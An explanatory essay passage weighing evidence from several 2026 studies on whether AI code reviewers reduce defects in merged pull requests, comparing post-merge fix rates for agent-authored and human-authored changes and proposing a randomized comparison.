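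If AI reviews help people make better decisions, people should reject more faulty changes. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), bot-written pull requests were merged at a 21.5% lower rate when Copilot had reviewed them than when it hadn't. Copilot may have helped maintainers notice bad changes, but the pull requests it reviewed may have contained worse code to begin with. The lower rate also doesn't show that maintainers rejected the right changes.

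Defects that appear after a merge are better evidence. OpenAI says fewer of its merged pull requests now need a bug fix later, and suggests that the reviewer is helping. It gives no numbers, and the models that write the code were also improving.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of merged agent-authored pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human-authored ones, which implies a human rate of about 2.8%. Information recorded at merge differed only slightly between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't, so someone looking for the risky ones would have to read the code.

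*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one large company, found no clear evidence that pull requests with an AI label needed more repairs. Developers who submitted them were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week than developers who submitted other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The study could not distinguish fixes to the earlier change from unrelated fixes, so its result is compatible with the higher rate in *Who Finishes the Job?*.

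Human reviewers miss many defects too. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved. An AI reviewer could therefore miss many bugs and still be an improvement.

Counts of later fixes include only the defects that somebody noticed. The shop's invoice page could show customers strangers' invoices for months before anyone reported it, and until then the page would count as a success. The counts also don't separate changes that had an AI review from those that didn't. A company with as many changes as Cloudflare could make that comparison by switching off its AI reviewer for a random share of low-risk changes, then tracing later bugs back to both groups.
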